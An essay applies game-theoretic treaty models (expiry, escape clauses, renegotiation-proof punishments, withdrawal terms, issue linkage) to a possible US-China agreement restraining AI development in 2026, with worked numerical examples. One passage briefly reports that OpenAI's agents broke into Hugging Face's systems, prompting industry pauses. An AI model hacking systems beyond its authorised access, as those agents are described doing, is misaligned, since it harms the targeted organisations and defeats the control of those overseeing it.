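In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) explains why states might want an agreement to expire. They are often unsure how it will divide the gains between them until they try it. In the simplest version of Koremenos's model, two states choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements. The second option takes more negotiating but lets them correct the division halfway through.

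Suppose two governments each expect restraint to be worth 5 a round, but it turns out to be worth 9 to one and 1 to the other. With δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 4 to the second government, so any temptation above 4 would lead it to cheat. Restoring an equal division raises that limit to 20.

Renegotiation is more valuable when states are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided, and less valuable when other events obscure the agreement's effects. Koremenos applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years with a review every five. Some members had feared that the treaty would obstruct European integration, but this fear proved groundless. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

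That pattern suits cases where experience can resolve the uncertainty. With AI, each advance could change who benefits from restraint, so one renegotiation would probably not be enough. The agreement's effects would also be hard to isolate. If AI progress slowed during the first term, governments might not know whether the agreement or a shortage of electricity had caused it.

### Paying to suspend the rules

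An escape clause lets a government break the rules for a while without ending the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study these clauses in trade, where a government may suddenly face intense pressure to protect an industry. Under the world trade rules they describe, the government can raise barriers temporarily if it compensates the exporters it harms or accepts equivalent retaliation. It then returns to the agreement with its reputation intact.

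Using an escape clause has to carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time. Suppose the gain from breaking the rules for one round is normally 2, a rare shock raises it to 30, and future cooperation is worth 18. Without an escape clause, a government hit by the shock breaks the agreement for good. If the penalty is 1, the government uses the clause in every round. If it is 25, the government prefers to break the agreement when the shock hits. If it is 10, the government follows the rules in normal rounds, uses the clause during the shock, and then returns to the rules.

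The cost must therefore exceed the normal temptation but stay below the value of future cooperation. This works for temporary shocks but not for a steady rise. In the running example, no cost meets both requirements from round 13 onwards, which is when restraint fails anyway.

A lead in AI is also harder to reverse than a tariff, because a government cannot unlearn what it discovered in a year of racing. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the American-Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s had no escape clause. For AI, narrow exceptions seem safer. MIRI's draft lets its technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and safety tests. A government that needed a larger exception could compensate its rival by letting it exceed the limit by the same amount.

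### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

If governments can renegotiate the terms of an agreement, they can also renegotiate the punishment for breaking it. Under grim trigger, a violation leads to an endless race, which is worth 1 a round to each side in the original prisoner's dilemma. If they forgave the violation and started again, each would get 3 a round, so both would rather cancel the punishment. If both expect to cancel it, the threat deters neither of them, because a government could race once, collect 5 and then propose a fresh start.

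An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both prefer to replace a punishment with something else. A punishment that benefits the victim can achieve this. Suppose the cheat must hold back for one round after a violation while the victim races. The victim gets 5 in that round, more than the 3 it would get from forgiving at once, so it insists on the punishment. The cheat gets 0 and then returns to mutual restraint.

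This deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as under tit-for-tat, but the retaliation does not start a cycle of revenge because the agreement authorizes it. A larger temptation requires a longer punishment. With δ = 0.9, ten rounds are enough to deter cheating when the temptation is at most 17.6. If the punishment lasted any longer, the cheater would rather race forever than accept it.

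For AI, the cheat might have to switch off some of its chips while the victim used more than its normal allowance. Inspectors would have to confirm that the cheat had stopped, and the victim's extra development would carry its own risks.

The threat in Gan's model of a pause is not renegotiation-proof, because the race that follows a timely finding gives each country 1.0, while a renewed pause would give each 2.5. Gan rules out a renewed pause by assuming that a country cannot stop a secret program once it has begun, but a real government could offer to stop one. Fudenberg and Koh find that permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is high, which makes a threat to race forever even harder to believe. Restraint also depends less on that threat in that case, because each side has its own reasons to slow down.

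### Restarting early and leaving openly

A scheduled restart can protect a leader even if monitoring fails. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause ends before a secret program can overtake the leader, but a 24-month pause is vulnerable to cheating that begins in roughly the first 16 months. Renewing a short pause removes this protection, because a program that began secretly in the first term could continue into the second. A short pause also does not stop the leader from secretly extending its lead.

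Ending a pause early reduces safety. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month pause and 7% with a 24-month pause, assuming the danger ends once either country completes the transition to the most advanced AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a pause can leave the world worse off if it fails to reduce risk, because it may use up political support and the leader's head start.

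Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the other parties time to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year. MIRI's draft agreement also requires a year, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so it could not legally leave in order to race.

Such harsh penalties for leaving could encourage secret cheating. If a government loses 50 by leaving openly, but a secret violation has a 30% chance of leading to the same loss, the expected loss from the violation is only 15. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make it much harder to leave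 and race, but they would also let each country cripple a rival that had complied.

### What can change in Plan A and in MIRI's draft

The AI Futures Project released its Plan A in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's *AI 2040* recommends this plan, in which government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They keep developing AI until 2035, pause at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

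In their summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe tradable limits that hold the growth of computing power to one doubling a year. They add that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to align AI with human intentions. The table compares the main terms of the two proposals.

| Term | What can change it |
|---|---|
| Plan A: growth of computing power | Set at one doubling a year |
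| Plan A: restart in 2040 | Lack of progress on alignment can delay it |
| MIRI: limits on training | Test results, unless either country vetoes the change |
| MIRI: notice and surrender of chips | Only a formal amendment |
| MIRI: response to violations | Ranges from sanctions to military action, depending on the threat |

Most of the adjustable terms depend on how dangerous AI is rather than on how tempting it is to break the agreement. Delaying the 2040 restart, for example, might improve safety, but both governments would have to hold back for longer just as a breakout became more valuable. Force is the main penalty that could grow with the stakes. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project also considers threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers.

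Plan A's slower growth in computing power would help with the shrinking response window. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months, one doubling a year would extend restraint from month 12.4 to month 21.9, which is well short of a five-year pause.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the plan's own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that risk is about 1.6% a quarter, which would lower a quarterly discount factor of 0.9 only to 0.89. The risk is probably higher around 2035 and 2040, when the terms change and each government has an obvious occasion to reconsider.

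### Every review is an occasion to leave

The harm from such occasions depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose an agreement lapses for good unless both governments renew it. With δ = 0.9 and a cooperation surplus of 2, the incentive condition is hardest to meet in the last round before each renewal. The table shows how likely renewal must be for restraint to hold in that round.

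| Temptation | Renewal every round | Every 4 rounds | Every 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 27% | 12% |
| 10 | 93% | 78% | 59% |
| 15 | 98% | 94% | 85% |

If a round lasts three months, the last two columns represent renewal every year and every five years. Frequent renewals require great confidence that both sides will keep renewing, even though they may seem well suited to fast-moving technology. If governments are sure that an agreement will lapse on a known date, restraint can unravel from that date back to the start.

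MIRI's draft avoids this by having no expiry date. Members would review the agreement every three years, and the existing terms would stay in force if they could not agree on new ones. A government could still use the review to demand better terms by threatening to leave. It may also have learned by then that the agreement favors its rival. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) includes this possibility in a model of agreements that any party can abandon at any time.

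Rigid terms can also make an agreement harder to reach. James Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* divides cooperation into two problems, bargaining over which deal to adopt and then enforcing it. The more states value the future, the harder they bargain, because they will have to live with the result for longer. Rosendorff and Milner argue that flexibility makes a first agreement easier to reach because less depends on it. But the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties can bargain over, and that Plan A leaves too much open.

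Governments could limit the bargaining by settling routine changes in advance. A formula could lower the training limit as tests showed algorithms improving, and raise each side's bond on a fixed schedule. Governments would still have to agree on how to measure algorithmic progress, and one that disliked the result could dispute the measurement.

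## How well the models fit the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development, so they have never tried any of these treaty terms on it. The steps they took in the autumn of 2026 were much more modest, but they help show which of the models' assumptions are realistic.

### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington in September. They agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

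Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts these positions. But in the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. EconoTimes points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism.

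The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account does not mention this, though it records Xi's wish to keep AI under human control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

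| Measure | Do both sides accept it? | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes | No |
| Incident channel | Yes | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Yes, by the American account | No, it limits use |
| American controls on chips and rented computing power | No | Yes, but only China's |

The only measure here that slows development is one the United States imposes on China. The models describe restraint that each side keeps up because the other does, and the two countries have no record of such restraint in AI development to test the models against. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to act together.

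### Companies make many of the decisions

Most of the models treat each state as a single player. The political scientist Joanne Gowa criticized this approach in *Anarchy, Egoism, and Third Images* (1986), an essay on Axelrod's work. She objected that "third image" explanations, which derive a state's behavior from the international system, leave out domestic politics.

In the United States, companies made the main decisions to slow down in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic did not propose to stop alone. According to Quartz (2026), it reasoned that a pause by one developer would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop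 under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so.

Then OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training. On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and so did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back if they were unsure of their competitors.

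Developers therefore face a dilemma much like the one between states, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests, and they cannot easily solve it alone. Amodei proposes that developers first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments finally coordinate with authoritarian states. The second step might require the American government to waive antitrust laws, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

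The White House chose a lighter approach, a one-page accord that six companies signed on September 29. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress for more, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

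The United States does not have a single set of payoffs. At least some of its developers say they want more restraint than the government wants. If one developer slows while the others continue, Beijing gains little and has no particular reason to reciprocate.

A government that promised restraint would also have to control its companies. Suppose that five developers each have a 5% chance per round of breaking the limit without their government's knowledge, and that the other state ends the agreement after any violation. The chance of a round without a violation is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.70. In the running example, this cuts the future loss from 9 to 2.3. Restraint then fails in round 5 instead of round 13, even though neither government has cheated.

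Leaders also change. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about eight quarterly rounds after December 2026. If an agreement began now with the numbers of the running example, the temptation would be 4.3 by then. The prospect of losing the agreement would deter cheating in that round only if a successor were at least 48% likely to keep it.

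### Payoffs that can change within months

A second objection concerns the payoffs. Robert Jervis argued in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) that game theorists take states' preferences as given, although how those preferences form is often what most needs explaining. The same applies to beliefs. Two governments may race because of what each thinks AI will do, and a payoff table includes the effects of those beliefs but doesn't explain why the governments hold them.

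In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but in September 2026 he advocated one. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. A model can show what follows from a higher estimate of the danger, but it could not have predicted that the attack would raise Amodei's estimate, or that the White House would respond to the same events with much less concern.

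Small disagreements about payoffs can also change which game the two sides are in. ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%. If we use that figure as a rough estimate of the chance of doom in the LessWrong essay's formula, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is on the boundary between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is only five times as bad, the boundary rises to 17% and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while if doom is twenty times as bad, the boundary falls to 5% and the game is a stag hunt. Two officials who both put the chance of doom at 10% could therefore disagree about whether assurance would be enough.

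If payoffs depend partly on what officials believe about AI, dialogue could shift those payoffs in favor of restraint, a possibility that models with fixed payoffs leave out. But officials who learned more about AI might instead be impressed mainly by its military value.

### Moves that the other side can misread

In the simplest models, each side sees after every round whether the other held back. Jervis doubted that states would agree on whether a side had held back, since a government can consider its own action cooperative or defensive while its rival considers it a defection.

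Amodei defines "pacing" as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, not as halting training. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and it released the model in early September. An observer in Beijing could hardly tell from this whether OpenAI had given up anything important.

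Export controls are even more ambiguous. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chips. From Washington's perspective, these goals are consistent, because a larger lead makes slowing down less risky. Bessent likewise called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. But to Beijing, the same controls can look like an attempt to win the race, since they slow only China.

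Even rare misreadings can lower the payoffs from tit-for-tat. Suppose two states play it with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each misreads the other's move in 1% of rounds. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average and starts a cycle of retaliation that only another mistake can end. In the long run, the states spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, so they average 2.25 a round instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes. A lower error rate delays the first mistake but leads to the same long-run average.

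More forgiving strategies do better. With these payoffs, a state can overlook up to a third of apparent violations before a very patient rival would gain by cheating occasionally. A growing temptation lowers that limit, to a sixth if T rises from 5 to 5.5.

The incident channel therefore has a value that does not appear in models with perfect information. At an error rate of 10%, the first mistake comes after about five rounds. If the channel cleared up half of all misreadings, the first mistake would come after about ten. This would require the two governments to use the channel for doubtful cases as well as emergencies, which they have not publicly promised to do.

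### Unequal rivals with several disputes

Many of the formulas assume that the players are equal, so they give both governments the same threshold. The United States is ahead in advanced chips and allows China to buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of these while China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. This is an American official's judgment, but the Chinese government would presumably agree that the two countries do not start from equal positions.

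When players differ, each has its own incentive condition, and the agreement holds only if both conditions are met. Suppose both players have a cooperation surplus of 1, but the leader's temptation is 1 and the follower's is 2. The leader then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, and the follower needs 0.67. If the leader transfers 0.2 per round to the follower for as long as both comply, the follower has less to gain by cheating and more to lose. The follower's minimum discount factor falls to 0.6, while the leader's rises to 0.6. A treaty with equal terms could therefore be less stable than one that compensates the side with more reason to cheat.

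American policy in 2026 has instead tried to keep the follower behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes and endorses Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If that is right, American developers could slow down somewhat without any Chinese promise. This restraint would depend on a lead rather than on reciprocity, and would last only as long as the lead did. Models of repeated games are less informative about restraint of this kind.

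The models also usually cover only AI, whereas Trump and Xi discussed trade and Taiwan as well in Shenzhen. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, suggested that both sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. He added that a farm deal would help Trump politically after the Republican Party's losses in the midterm elections. His comment supports Gowa's point about domestic politics.

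Linking issues can strengthen an agreement, because a country that cheats has more to lose. Suppose that breaking a trade truce would bring a gain of 1 now and a loss of 6 later, while cheating on an AI agreement would bring a gain of 8 and a loss of 5. Without a link, the AI agreement fails because the gain from cheating exceeds the loss. If a violation of either agreement ends both, the combined gain is 9 and the combined loss is 11, so both survive.

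But the link also means that a dispute over any other issue can end restraint on AI. If a crisis over Taiwan or trade has a 5% chance per round of ending all cooperation, the future loss in the running example falls from 9 to 5.9, and restraint fails in round 10 instead of round 13.

The two-player models also leave out others who matter. The new American controls reach data centers in other countries, so Washington already depends partly on third states to enforce them. The two governments disagree on how many states should take part. EconoTimes reports that Xi called for shared international rules and technical standards in July, whereas Trump rejects global rules but is willing to talk to Xi directly. The two-player model is closer to the arrangement Trump prefers.

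### Bargaining over who gives up what

All these enforcement models assume that the two sides have already agreed on what to enforce. That matters because patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, as Fearon showed in his 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement.

A simple version of the argument shows the effect of growing stakes. Suppose there are two possible agreements, each favoring a different government. Compared with a race, the favored government would gain x a year and the other a smaller amount, y. Each government can hold out for the agreement it prefers or give in. Let r be the discount rate and γ the rate at which an agreement's benefits grow.

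A government that waits loses y a year. If its rival gives in, it gains the difference between the two agreements for good, which is worth (x − y)/(r − γ). In the equilibrium where neither knows when the other will yield, these have to balance, so each government gives in at a rate of

(r − γ) · y/(x − y) per year.

Growth lowers this rate, as patience does. The table uses x = 4, y = 2 and r = 0.5. The middle column shows the largest first-year temptation that the government with the worse terms would resist to avoid losing the agreement, if the temptation grows as fast as the benefits.

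| Growth rate (γ) | Largest temptation deterred | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 20 months |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 20.0 | 60 months |

The growth that makes an agreement five times as strong also makes the governments take five times as long to reach it. In this model, the delay is wasted time, and on average each government ends up no better off than if it had accepted the worse terms at the start.

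If the temptation grows and the benefits of cooperation do not, the talks take no longer than before, but the agreement doesn't last as long. In the running example, all-or-nothing restraint that both sides expect to last would fail after 39 months if they signed today. If they first negotiated for a year, it would last only 27 months. And if both sides expected it to fail, they would have little reason to negotiate seriously.

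Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States and China have reached this stage. They have not exchanged proposals about whose computing power to cap or at what level. They disagreed in Shenzhen about whether to have rules at all, so Fearon's model describes a problem they would face later.

### Many explanations for the same race

Nearly all the models are compatible with the absence of an agreement, so it does not confirm the pessimistic ones. A mutual race is an equilibrium in the stag hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, and in every repeated version of either. The folk theorem is compatible with restraint as well as racing, so neither outcome would be a good test of it. To learn which model fits, we have to look at what the governments do while they race.

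| Why there is no limit | What could change this | What governments would probably do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Each fears that the other would cheat | Better verification | Propose inspections |
| Cheating would pay even if both could see it | Larger penalties or benefits | Discuss sanctions, deposits or sabotage |
| They disagree about the terms | A compromise | Put forward competing drafts |
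| At least one thinks the danger is small | New evidence of danger | Show little interest in any limit |

American behavior fits the last row best. The White House has opposed global rules, answered the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord, and tightened the controls that keep China behind. The administration's claim that it cannot pause because China won't fits the first row, but a government that believed this would probably be asking for inspections.

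China's behavior is harder to interpret, since Xi's calls for coordination could reflect real concern about the danger or a wish to slow the country in the lead. The official account of the Shenzhen meeting records no offer by China to limit its own development. A specific offer to accept inspectors would be much better evidence of real concern than another speech.

### What simple models can still establish

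Modelers have answered many of these objections by changing the models. Powell derived the concern for relative gains from the threat of force instead of assuming it, which is the kind of explanation Jervis wanted. Fearon added a bargaining stage before enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh modeled the players as companies, and Gan added the cost of monitoring. The objections therefore don't rule out using game theory, but each improvement adds quantities that nobody has measured.

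Another reply is that an unrealistic model can still refute a plausible general claim, because one counterexample is enough, even if its numbers are invented. The growth formula shows that rising stakes need not eventually destroy a bargain, because the value of future cooperation may rise just as fast. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not make a race less likely once each side expects the other to go ahead.

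The claim that the United States cannot pause because China won't treats China's choice as fixed, but an agreement is meant to make each side's choice depend on the other's. Determining whether China would hold back if the United States did requires evidence about China, which the models do not provide.

Some results hold under most of the changes discussed here. If the temptation and the surplus both grow by 10% a round in the running example, restraint lasts indefinitely with perfectly obedient companies, with five unreliable ones, or with a 5% risk of a crisis over something else. If only the temptation grows, all-or-nothing restraint eventually fails in all three cases. The relative growth rates therefore matter more than the exact payoffs. Similarly, faster detection makes secret cheating less attractive whether the players are companies or states, although the inspections it requires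 may be too expensive or reveal too much.

The dates the models give are far less reliable. Accounting for unreliable companies alone moved the failure in the running example from round 13 to round 5, and a treaty length based on Gan's model would depend on a monitoring cost that Gan had to guess.
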